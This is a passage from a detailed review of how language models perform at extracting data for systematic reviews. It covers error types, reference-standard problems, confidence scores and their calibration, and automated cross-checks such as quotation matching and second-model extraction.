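| Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, recall of three models | 52–84% | 21–76% |
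| o3 on insomnia trials | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Kasireddy and colleagues, recall | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Marking rules account for some of these gaps. Oami and colleagues were lenient with incomplete descriptions, and the developers of the insomnia system accepted any wording with the right meaning, but both required exact numbers. Numerical results are probably also harder to extract. A trial usually has one design and one country but may report the same outcome for several groups, times and analyses, and a model has to choose among them. Bianchi and colleagues found the same pattern with Elicit, which did best on study design and worst on interventions and their effects.

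The health-economics study only partly fits this pattern. Costs had the highest share of wrong values, at 25.4%, which Wang-Silvanto and colleagues attribute to the many ways in which papers report them. But accuracy was lowest for study characteristics, at 62.7%, compared with 65.8% for costs and 84.2% for use of healthcare, such as hospital stays. The percentages imply only six study-characteristic items per paper, or 102 values in all, so one or two poorly worded questions could have lowered the figure.

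Other results suggest that a field's difficulty depends more on how much judgement it requires than on whether it is numeric. In the troponin test, the top three models averaged 97.1% on the numbers that describe how strongly calcium binds, higher than their average for all seven items. The expert's prompt had specified exactly what to look for.

Some fields in SciLitBench are very hard to extract even though they contain no numbers. The best models got the publication year right 97% of the time. For fields with several labels, Zabaleta and Lin measured overlap, which is the number of labels shared by the model and the reference divided by the number that appear in either. The best overlap was 0.70 for a paper's subject area, 0.61 for the stage of the review it automated and 0.37 for its technical approach. No model found more than 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that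 the researchers had recorded. The 22 models are mostly older and smaller than the commercial ones above, so the ranking of fields by difficulty is more informative than the scores.

Machine extraction can fail even on fields that people find easy. Funding statements use standard wording and usually have their own heading, but Lagisz and colleagues got an acceptable prompt for them in only one of the six reviews where they tried. Elicit also incorrectly counted ethics approval as evidence that a study had preregistered its protocol. The team found no statistically significant difference between types of data, but only six of their variables required a single number, and three of those failed.

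Because of these differences, an overall score can be misleading about the data that matter most. Suppose a model correctly fills in 95% of the 80 descriptive cells on a form and 75% of the 20 outcome cells. Its overall accuracy is 91%, but a quarter of the values going into the meta-analysis are wrong.

### Errors in the reference standard

Errors in the reference standard distort all these scores. Let *a* be the machine's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference values that are wrong. If the errors are independent, and a wrong machine value never happens to match a wrong reference value, then

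$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1 - e)$$

In the two trials described in the previous section, about 15% of items were still wrong after double extraction. A machine that made no errors would score only about 85% if it were marked against data of that quality. Such a test can also overstate a machine's accuracy, because it counts an answer as correct when the machine and the people make the same mistake, such as copying the same misleading number from an abstract.

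Blinded adjudication can correct errors in a reference standard. Where two extractions differ, an adjudicator receives both entries and the paper, without knowing who or what produced each entry, and decides which one the paper supports. An adjudicator who knew which entry was human might judge it more leniently. The developers of otto-SR produced their reference data by blinded adjudication of the original reviews' extractions. That probably explains how people could score as low as 79.7%, since no human errors would show up if the human data were assumed to be correct.

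Lagisz and colleagues used a simpler method to correct their reference data. Two people had extracted or cross-checked all of it, either for the original reviews or, where a review lacked a variable, for this test. Whenever Elicit's answer differed from the reference, the team checked its supporting quotation and reasoning, and went back to the paper if necessary. They found eight human errors, less than 1% of the values. This method could not detect an error where Elicit gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

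Still, human error explains little of Elicit's shortfall. Across the 26 variables extracted for this test, the two people disagreed with each other on 1.9% of values, while Elicit disagreed with the agreed answers on 10.6%. Most of these variables recorded whether a paper contained a particular statement, which may be why people did much better here than in the studies of outcome data.

A reference can also include values that no model could have found in the papers. Some of the insomnia review's data came only from letters to the trials' authors, so GPT-4o scored lower for not extracting those values.

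The opposite problem arises when a model has already seen the answers. Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, dropped GPT-5 from their main analysis because its training data probably included the published extraction table they used as a reference. Any test that reuses a published review runs this risk with newer models. The developers of the insomnia system avoided it by using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, three months before the review came out. Oami and colleagues checked for a related effect and found similar accuracy on freely available and paywalled papers. This makes it less likely that the models had memorised the papers, but it can't rule out exposure to the answers.

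When language models agree with each other more often than with human-extracted data, that is sometimes a sign of a problem in the human data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares two language models with human data from a review of 536 simulations of COVID-19. One column recorded whether a simulation built on an existing one. The models gave the same answer 87.1% of the time but matched the human data only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time. The human data may contain errors, or both models may have read the column's definition in a way the reviewers didn't intend, and finding out which requires checking the papers.

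Some researchers compare a model's answers with those of several experts instead of with a single correct answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts separately answered questions about each of 24 papers on a virus that might cause breast cancer. The researchers measured how well the experts agreed, then added a model's answers as if it were a fourth expert and measured agreement again. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano didn't lower agreement by a statistically significant amount. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that the virus causes cancer.

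This approach suits questions of judgement, and many of the questions were about how strong or reliable the evidence was. But it is a lenient test when the experts disagree. At least two of the three experts chose the same option on 92% of multiple-choice questions, but this always happens when a question has only two options. On a standard measure that corrects for chance, their agreement was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

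### Hallucination or interpretation

Long and colleagues argue that many apparent hallucinations are differences of interpretation. They had GPT-4o answer 17 questions about each of 187 papers on the use of AI in medical education, then compared its 3,179 answers with those in a published review. The model and the human reviewers disagreed on 769 of them, or 24.2%.

The researchers then compared both sets of answers with the papers. In 330 of the disagreements, both answers were complete and justifiable. In another 253, one or both lacked detail or used a neighbouring category, such as placing a course one level too high on a scale of learning outcomes. GPT-4o was clearly inaccurate in 48 cases (1.5%) and the human reviewers in 139 (4.4%). GPT-4o would have scored 75.8% if marked only against the human table, but it scored 98.5% if only clear inaccuracies count as errors. The gap between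 these two scores for the same answers is nearly as large as the gap between the results of the health-economics study and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study.

The human reviewers seem to have found the same questions difficult. When members of the team extracted five of the items again for 30 papers, they agreed with the original reviewers about as often as the model did, and they disagreed on the same questions, such as why a study had used AI. No model can match the reference every time when a question has several defensible answers.

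The 1.5% figure warrants caution. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with the papers, and the researchers sorted the errors it found. They examined only answers on which GPT-4o and the human reviewers disagreed, so the figure excludes any errors they shared. The researchers had also adjusted their prompts on the same papers until agreement with the human answers stopped improving.

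The larger limitation is that none of the 17 questions asked for a mean, a standard deviation or a count of events in each group. For the knee trial in the first section, the argument would justify a mean of 31.0 if the column's definition allowed it, but not a mean of 43.0. It also doesn't apply to most of the errors in the sepsis study. Between 73% and 93% of the outcome errors there, depending on the model, were omissions of data that the paper contained, and leaving out a reported number of deaths, for example, is an error under any interpretation.

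Fabrication seems to be uncommon, though reports vary. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found no fabricated data, which they attribute to the platform's restriction to the uploaded papers. But Elicit, which also read from uploaded papers, sometimes reported a conflict-of-interest statement in a paper that didn't have one.

### Repeating the same extraction

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it generates text partly by chance. To measure this, Lagisz and colleagues repeated their whole test from different Elicit accounts, using the same prompts and papers. The extracted values matched exactly in 476 of 536 cases (89%).

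The quotations and written reasoning that Elicit gave to support its values were much less stable. Lagisz and colleagues report that the quotations matched between runs in 46% of cases and the reasoning in 30%. The 46% may be the share of quotations that differed, because the paper lists 200 matches out of 536 (37%) and 248 mismatches (46%). A different quotation isn't necessarily wrong, since papers often state the same fact in several places, but a reviewer who records the quotation as the source of a value may not get it back on a second run.

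Outcome extraction was less repeatable in the sepsis study. Oami and colleagues ran each extraction three times over several weeks, and the outcome answers were consistent in 45% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. They used the models' ordinary web interfaces, where they couldn't control the version or the randomness. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak set the randomness to zero and saw only small differences in formatting when they repeated prompts in early trials. Reviewers who connect to a model through their own software can often set this too, but many commercial tools don't offer the setting.

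Overall accuracy can stay almost the same despite these changes. Elicit scored 86.6% on the first run and 85.6% on the second, a difference well within chance, but 19 values went from right to wrong between the runs and 10 went from wrong to right. A team that corrects the errors in one run and then extracts the data again will have to check the new run too, because some errors will be in different cells.

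## Why a wrong value carries no warning

Many extraction systems give each value a confidence score, meant to indicate how likely the value is to be correct. These scores separate right values from wrong ones better than chance, but many wrong values still score high, so reviewers can't rely on checking only the low-scoring cells. A score reflects how well a value fits the text the model received, and often the error started in that text or in the form the model had to fill.

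### Where values go wrong

Tables can lose their structure when software converts a paper's PDF into text. Suppose the knee trial's results table had a row for hospital admissions, with an empty cell under exercise and a 2 under usual care. Some software drops the empty cell, so the row reaches the model as "Hospital admissions 2". In every other row the first number belongs to the exercise group, so the model enters the 2 for that group.

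Merged cells and multi-level headers cause similar misalignments, according to *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025). In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract the results of a lung cancer trial in a single pass. The model swapped the treatment groups' median survival times in two subgroups. A shifted column could have caused that error, but so could a mistake by the model itself.

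The best systems now handle most tables well but still have trouble with charts. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 ways of converting documents on 4,317 pages, many from business documents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 on tables and 74.1 on charts. Chart scores across all systems ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, and several systems by default described a chart in words without extracting its data. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which makes the top-scoring system.

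Some pipelines don't pass figures to the model. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated review system that sends the model the paper's text and can't reliably extract data from figures, supplementary files or complex multi-page tables. If a trial's main result appears only in a graph, the model may return "not reported" or take a similar number from the text.

A paper can also contain several numbers that seem to fit one cell. The report of SELECT2, a stroke trial, gives deaths in hospital (42 of 178 people with one treatment, 44 of 174 with the other) and deaths within 90 days (68 of 177 and 71 of 171). One automated system entered the hospital deaths as the 90-day deaths, according to *MetaRigor* (2026). The risk of death with one treatment divided by the risk with the other is about 0.93 at both time points, so the result calculated from the wrong deaths would also have looked normal.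 In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026), 518 of 2,403 spurious results (21.6%) involved a real pair of variables attached to the wrong method, effect size or condition.

Sometimes the form a model has to fill in causes the error. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models social media posts with reply counts but not the text of the replies, then asked about the mood of the replies. GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of trials when it could respond in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with required fields. When the form included an "insufficient evidence" option, it never made one up. That option helped other models less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made up answers in 90% of trials, and nine models with downloadable weights did so in 60% to 100%.

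In a second test, Usman used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to pick the customer's mood from a list, and it always made one up. It never made up a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text box. Posts and tickets are not research papers, but review forms also have both restricted and free-text fields. A cell that accepts only whole numbers can't hold "not reported", so a model might enter 27 for the number of opioid users in the knee trial.

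A derived value can be wrong even when the model has copied every number correctly. The standard deviation for the exercise group is 2.0 × √100 = 20.0. A model that used the 106 people randomised instead of the 100 measured would get 20.6, and one that used the 82 regular attenders would get 18.1. None of these results appears in the paper, so a reviewer can't tell which is right by searching for the number.

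### Three confidence signals and what they measure

Reviewers can get a confidence score from a single model in three ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The log-probability score is the average logarithm of those probabilities over the *n* tokens of a value:

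$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the value's tokens, and *x* is all the text before them, including the instructions, the form, the converted paper and any working the model has already written. A score near 0 means that every token had a probability close to 1. Because *x* includes the converted paper but not the original, the score can't show whether the two differ.

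That explains why each of the errors above can score high:

- **Shifted column.** Once the empty cell has gone, 2 is the most likely number for the exercise group.
- **Missing figure.** "Not reported" is the likely answer for a text that doesn't contain the result.
- **Several candidates.** The 42 of 178 deaths are real and appear beside the word "mortality".
- **Required cell.** If the software rules out answers that don't fit the form before it calculates probabilities, "not reported" can't compete with a number.
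- **Miscalculation.** After the model has written 2.0 × √106, the answer 20.6 is almost certain.

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested how closely models' confidence follows the text when they extract names and other details from reports about cyberattacks. Adding one sentence with a false attribution reversed high-confidence judgements in at least 95.6% of the 45 cases.

Log-probabilities can also be too uniform to be much help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *VERDI* (2026) tested models that judged whether scientific abstracts supported a claim. For 99.4% of the judgements, the model gave its answer a probability above 0.999.

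The second signal is the model's stated confidence, a number such as 90 out of 100 or a label such as "high" that it writes next to each value. This rating is also generated text, based on the same converted paper, and models tend to rate themselves highly. In Qian's test, more than 97% of the ratings were between 80 and 100, although most of the extracted items counted as wrong. *meta-pipe* calls its model-generated scores uncalibrated and uses them only to decide what to look at first.

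The third signal is agreement across repeated runs, often called self-consistency. The model extracts a value several times, and the score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If three of five runs return 34.0, the score is 0.6. This can expose a random slip, such as two digits swapped in one run. It is less likely to expose a shifted column, because every run uses the same converted table.

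Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, measured repeatability separately from accuracy. They had an older model, LLaMA 3-70B, extract 116 fields from 16 public health studies ten times each, and counted a field as reliable if all ten answers matched, whether or not they were right. On average, 7.1 of the ten answers were identical, even with the model's randomness set almost to zero. In the sepsis study, Oami and colleagues found that repeated answers were much more consistent for background data (76% to 91%, depending on the model) than for outcomes.

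### Calibration and AUC

Researchers judge confidence scores in two ways. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of values that are correct, so that 90% of the values with a score of 0.9 are right. To measure this, researchers sort the values into groups by score, take the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\text{share correct}_k - \text{average score}_k\right|$$

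The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Group *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* values, and 0 is perfect.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank correct values above wrong ones. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) explains that AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties broken at random. An AUC of 1 means every correct value scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

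Confidence scores can be well calibrated but have a poor AUC, or the reverse. Suppose 950 of 1,000 values are right and the model gives all of them a score of 0.95. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 and they are no help in deciding which values to check first. If every correct value instead scored 0.3 and every wrong one 0.2, the AUC would be 1 despite very poor calibration. Reviewers need a high AUC to choose which values to check, and good calibration to estimate how many errors remain among the rest.

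### The three signals compared on invoices

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared the three signals on the same set of business invoices, not scientific papers. GPT-4o filled in a form with 55 possible fields and got 26.6% of fields wrong. For stated confidence, it rated each answer from 0 to 100, and for agreement, it extracted each field five times.

Kumar then built a system called ExtractConf, which adds a second reading and information about the document. In the first reading, the model fills in the form one field at a time. In the second, it goes through the document and lists the values it finds. The first tends to produce a value even for a field that the invoice lacks, while the second tends to miss values that don't stand out on the page, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. The system also measures how clearly the character recognition software could read the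 relevant area and how sharp the image was there, and it checks whether both readings used the same part of the page.

A classifier, a program trained on examples with known answers, combined 40 such measurements into one score. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields and tested it on another 267, of which about 71 were wrong.

| Score | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
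| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier using only token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier using only character recognition | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| Classifier without the second reading | 0.911 | 0.184 |
| Full ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| Full ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

A reviewer who accepted every field with a log-probability or stated-confidence score above 0.5 would have accepted all 267 fields, including the 71 wrong ones. The ranking of the three simple signals is uncertain because, with only 71 wrong fields, each AUC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.07.

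Kumar argues that document quality is such a useful signal because most of the errors began in the document. If blurred print turns a 3 into an 8, the model copies the 8 and gives it a high probability, whereas the recognition software may record that the character was hard to read. Most recent papers are digital files with clean text, so document quality would probably help less with them than with old scans.

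In the table, token probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.705 when averaged, and 0.880 when a trained classifier could use more than the average, such as the lowest probability in each value. The second reading, added last, raised the AUC by 0.017. To train such a classifier, a review team would need its own set of values with known answers. Without further training, ExtractConf's AUC fell to 0.858 on a set of shop receipts.

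One of Kumar's figures can't be right as described. He reports that 99.1% of values were correct in the 80% of fields with the highest confidence. But only 73.4% of all fields were correct, so even a ranking that put every correct value first would reach only 73.4 / 80 = 91.8%. Elsewhere he attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band was smaller.

### The closest measurement on trial papers

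Ren and colleagues provide similar data for clinical trial papers, but with a different kind of score. They extracted 804 results from 30 cancer trials, each a survival time or response rate with its 95% confidence interval. A result counted as correct only if all three numbers matched the paper. Three models worked together and reread the sources over three rounds of correction. The system then labelled each result high, medium or low based on its consistency across the rounds. The label therefore combines agreement across repeated runs with agreement between different models, which the next section covers.

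| Label | Results | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 | 71 |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 17 |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 804 | 690 | 114 |

The labels were useful, because a reviewer who checked the 63 results labelled medium or low would have found 43 errors. But the other 71 errors, 62% of the total, were labelled "high". Ren and colleagues don't give an AUC, but the counts imply one of about 0.68 if ties count as half, which is close to the figures for the simple signals on invoices.

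Ren and colleagues traced 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors to poor-quality sources, such as low-resolution graphs, or to trials whose earlier and later reports gave different numbers. They recommend checking high-confidence results wherever either problem exists. Correcting those 50 errors would raise accuracy among the high-confidence results from 90.4% to 97.2%. A reviewer would also have to check the correct results from the same kinds of source, so the work saved depends on how many there are. Several members of the team work for HopeAI, which supplied one of the three models.

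### What an AUC of 0.70 is worth

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values and gets 50 wrong, and its confidence scores have an AUC of 0.70. The reviewers have time to check 200 values, so they choose the 200 with the lowest scores.

The AUC alone doesn't determine how many errors they'll find, because that also depends on how the scores are distributed. Assume that correct and wrong values both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. If the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

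$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a point. An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to *d* = 0.74, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily. The cut-off that selects 200 values is 0.89 standard deviations below the average for correct values. About 19% of the correct values fall below it (178 of 950), along with 44% of the wrong ones (22 of 50).

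| | Random choice | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.928 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found by checking 200 values | 10 | 22 | 43 |
| Errors left among the other 800 | 40 | 28 | 7 |
| Error rate among the other 800 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Values to check to find 45 errors | 900 | 715 | 250 |

With an AUC of 0.70, the reviewers find more than twice as many errors as they would by checking values at random. 28 errors remain among the 800 values that looked safe, so the error rate there has fallen only from 5% to 3.5%. To find 45 of the 50 errors, they would have to check nearly three-quarters of the table. They also wouldn't know roughly how many errors remained unless they checked a sample of the accepted values.

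Real scores can do better or worse than this at the same AUC. In Ren and colleagues' test, the 63 results labelled medium or low confidence included 43 errors, whereas normally distributed scores would have put about 21 errors among the 63 least confident results. The labels identified a small group of very doubtful results but gave no way of ranking the other 741. Stated confidence often has the opposite weakness. If a model rates nearly everything at 90 or 95, there is no clear group of 200 low scores.

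### When scores sort errors well

Like ExtractConf, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) provides evidence that better confidence scores are possible. In its test on insurance files, values scored above 0.85 agreed with expert judgement more than 95% of the time, and values scored between 0.70 and 0.85 did so about 85% of the time. An insurer could reasonably have staff check only the values with lower scores. Errors matter more in a meta-analysis, and up to 5% of the values accepted without a check could still be wrong.

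Signals from inside a model can also help identify wrong values. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash extract values from business documents. They then gave the values and page images to a small open-weight model and trained a classifier on that model's internal calculations. The classifier's AUC was 0.914, compared with 0.730 for one that used only the small model's output probabilities.

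The improvement didn't carry over well to new kinds of document. On two sets of official forms that the classifier had not seen, the AUC was 0.543 and 0.795. The team had more success with a second score, which rates whether the system found the right place on the page. After they labelled about 120 fields from each new set, the second score's AUC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one set and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. Reviews differ in subject and forms, so a review team would probably have to check a similar number of values by hand before relying on such a score.

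Knowing which documents are difficult can be more informative than the model's own confidence score. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) had a model extract how narrowed each heart artery was. The model's best probability-based signal had an AUC of 0.580 alone. A score based on the artery, the severity of the narrowing and the amount of calcium reached 0.805, and adding the signal raised that to 0.862. Of the model's 110 errors, 41 were in the more confident half of its answers.

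Output from newer models can also be usefully ranked, although the models' stated confidence remains a poor guide to correctness. Qian ranked the attacker names extracted by GPT-6.1-Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, by combining agreement across repeated runs with how often each name appeared in the report. The share of names counted as correct was 45 percentage points higher among the top 30% than among all names. For vulnerabilities and attack techniques, ranking by repeated-run agreement gave smaller gains of 12 to 16 points with two cheaper models.

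Agreement between repeated runs was also the best of the three signals on Kumar's invoices. There is weak evidence for the same result outside data extraction. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement tracked correctness slightly better than stated confidence did on hard science questions, but the test had only 50 questions and neither signal was reliable enough to use alone.

### What no score covers

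Even a very good score applies only to its own entry. If reviewers haven't decided which participants to include, they can't use the score to determine whether their column should contain the knee trial's 34.0 or its 31.0. They also can't use it to detect a standard error that the trialists mislabelled as a standard deviation.

The largest gap in confidence scores is that they don't cover omissions, the most common machine error in several of the tests described earlier. If a model leaves out the row for a treatment group, the missing values get no score and don't count towards the AUC. In the lung cancer trial that Ren and colleagues used as an example, the single-pass extraction left out two of the 12 subgroup rows. Sorting the remaining rows by confidence would not show a reviewer that any were missing.

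When the model writes "not reported", that entry could have a confidence score, but the score can be equally high whether the paper lacks the value or the model missed it. *EviStreams* (2026), an analysis of machine extraction for medical reviews, includes 63 cases out of 1,003 in which the model wrote "not reported" for a count or group size that the paper plainly stated.

Filtering by confidence can add omissions. Jacobson, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization*, ran each extraction ten times on 64 materials science papers and discarded any value that appeared in fewer than three runs. All 14 remaining data points were correct, but they came from only five papers, and the model had received no figures. Their accuracy doesn't show how many correct values the filter discarded or how many measurements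 appeared only in graphs.

Omissions also tend to cluster, so a table can look nearly complete while one paper is badly covered. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026), a model missed 29 records for one class of drug compounds. Twenty-four came from a single paper, and 21 of those 24 belonged to five compounds the model had left out entirely.

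## What automated cross-checks catch and miss

A confidence score depends on the text a model received and on the model's answer. Software can also test that answer against other evidence, such as the paper's wording, the other numbers in the row or a second model's extraction. These checks take little enough computing to run on every cell before a person opens a paper.

### Matching the quotation to the paper

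The model supplies a quotation with each value, and software rejects the value if it can't find the quotation in the paper's text. The strictest version requires an exact match. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, also accepted quotations that differed from the source in capitalization or minor symbols, or that used an ellipsis to skip words in the middle.

Matching quotations against the source text catches invented evidence. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, applied this check to facts about plants and animals, such as how much light a plant tolerates. The match rejected 15% of the roughly 6.8 million values the model produced. A second filter, for values outside an allowed list or range, rejected only 0.14%. A language model had written the short source texts, so the rates for research papers could be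 quite different. When Wang repeated the match on the stored records, only 90.1% of the quotations passed. The first match should already have removed the rest, so the checking software needs testing too.

As Wang points out, a match shows only that the words are in the source. Suppose the knee trial's paper contains this sentence: "Mean pain with exercise and usual care was 39.0 and 45.0 at 6 weeks, and 34.0 and 42.0 at 12 weeks." A model could quote it in full and enter any two of the four numbers as the groups' 12-week means. Only one of the 12 possible entries (4 × 3) is right, but the quotation would match the source with any of them.

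Reviewers could add a rule that the value must appear in the quotation. That would catch an invented number attached to a real sentence, but it would fail on calculated values. The rule would accept 2.0 as the exercise group's standard deviation, because the results table contains 2.0 as the standard error, and reject the correct 20.0, which appears nowhere in the paper. Converting standard errors in a separate step, as Cochrane advises, avoids this problem.

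Zhang and colleagues measured how often genuine quotations fully support the claims they are attached to. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the other claims had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the usual problem was an incomplete quotation rather than a false claim. A table cell contains a simpler claim than a sentence of clinical advice, but its quotation can also be incomplete. For example, "34.0 (2.0)" supports the number but doesn't show the group or time point, so the quotation should include the row label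 and column heading.

Checking quotations against the source paper doesn't catch omissions, because an answer of "not reported" has no quotation to check. It can also create omissions. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on students' evaluations of teaching, two models had to support every positive answer with an exact excerpt, and the software changed the answer to negative if the excerpt was missing or didn't fit. Under a rule like that, a damaged character in the converted text could turn a correct positive answer into an incorrect negative one.

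### Arithmetic and range rules

These rules use the numbers in the row, sometimes with a few extra ones from the paper. For the knee trial, software could apply the following:

- The numbers randomised to each group must add up to the total (106 + 104 = 210).
- A group can't have more people measured than randomised, or more people with an event than it has members.
- Mean pain must lie between 0 and 100.
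- If one group has a count of adverse events, the other should have one too.
- The standard deviation should be roughly the size that other trials found on the same scale.

The last rule catches a standard error entered in the standard deviation column. If the other trials have standard deviations of about 20, a 2.0 stands out. When there are no other trials, software can calculate the standardised mean difference. It is −0.39 with the correct standard deviations and −8.0 / 2.05 = −3.9 with the standard errors, which is far larger than anyone would expect from an exercise programme. A trial that recruited very similar people could have a small standard deviation, so the software should flag the value for a person to check instead of correcting it.

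Automated checks miss wrong numbers that look plausible. A mean of 43.0 or 39.0 is within range, and so is a standard deviation of 20.6 instead of 20.0. If a model swaps the two groups' results, the totals may stay the same. One review wrongly recorded 482 people as having heart failure, and that number would probably have passed too, because the group had at least that many people.

Journals use similar rules on manuscripts. *AI-assisted peer review* describes software that flags inconsistent or implausible numbers as a first pass. One such tool, statcheck, checks for inconsistent p-values, but *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review* notes that it depends heavily on papers reporting their results in a particular format.

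Arithmetic can also expose an error in the source, which comparing the extracted data with the source cannot do. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, the orthopaedic test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, reports in its abstract that at least one model was fully correct on 365 of 384 values (95.1%). Its results table sorts the same 384 values into nine categories, and the five with at least one fully correct answer add up to 339 (88.3%). The counts for each kind of data also add up to 339, so the 365 is probably a mistake. Two models could both quote the abstract word for word, and only the addition would reveal a problem.

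The next table shows how both checks handle possible errors in the knee trial's exercise column, assuming that the value must appear in the quotation.

| Wrong entry | Correct entry | Quotation match | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pain 43.0 (digits swapped) | 34.0 | Caught | Passes |
| Mean pain 39.0 (6-week mean) | 34.0 | Passes | Passes |
| Mean pain 42.0 (groups swapped) | 34.0 | Passes | Passes |
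| Standard deviation 2.0 | 20.0 | Passes | Caught |
| Adverse events "not reported" | 3 | Nothing to match | Caught, because usual care has a count |
| 27 people taking opioids | "Not reported" | Caught | Passes, if usual care has a number too |

Both checks miss a real number from the wrong group or time point.

### Extraction by a second model

A second model can catch misplaced numbers if it reads the paper correctly where the first did not. It receives the paper and the form but not the first model's answers. Software compares the two sets of answers, and people look at the disagreements.

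An early test used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading models in the spring of 2024. The researchers took 22 papers about 10 prostate cancer trials, refined their prompts on five and tested on the other 17. Each model alone got about 90% of values right. The two models gave the same answer for 342 of 391 values (87%), and 94% of those answers were correct. On the other 49 values, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%, so disagreement was a good reason to check the source paper.

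The researchers then tried cross-critique, in which each model is given the other's answer and checks it against the paper. Afterward, the models agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed values, and 76% of those answers were right. On the other 24, GPT-4-turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 45%.

Cross-critique saves work but hides some errors. About 21 of the 342 original agreements were wrong, and these errors remain even if people check all 49 disagreements. If people check only the 24 values on which the models still disagree after the critique, they do 25 fewer checks but accept about 6 more wrong values, because the models now agree on them. The error counts are approximate because the researchers averaged accuracy across papers. Precision among the original agreements was 100% and recall was 92%, which suggests that most of the shared errors were omissions.

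In the orthopaedic test, both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 values (82%). Not counting partly correct answers, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 values and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. Both were wrong on 15 of the same values, compared with about 25 × 21 / 384 = 1.4 if their errors were independent. Six of the 15 came from one of the eight papers, so a difficult or unclear paper may explain part of the overlap. Vivekanantha and colleagues don't say whether the models gave the same wrong answer in each case. A comparison would still have caught the errors where their answers differed.

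Both models were only partly correct on another 28 values, and the researchers counted these as agreements. GPT-5.2 did not give a fully correct answer for 56 values in total, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed at least half of them.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose two models extract 1,000 values and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 values (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). If some of the errors have a common cause, the number will be higher, say 50. Suppose also that when both are wrong about the same value, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would then miss about 6 wrong values in the first case and 30 in the second.

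| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 20 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Error rate among agreed values | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| First model's errors exposed | 94 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

When the models share errors, they agree on 880 values instead of 816. This makes the extraction look more reliable, but neither model has improved, and the error rate among the agreed values is more than four times as high. That rate was 6% in the prostate cancer test, so those two models must have shared about half of their errors.

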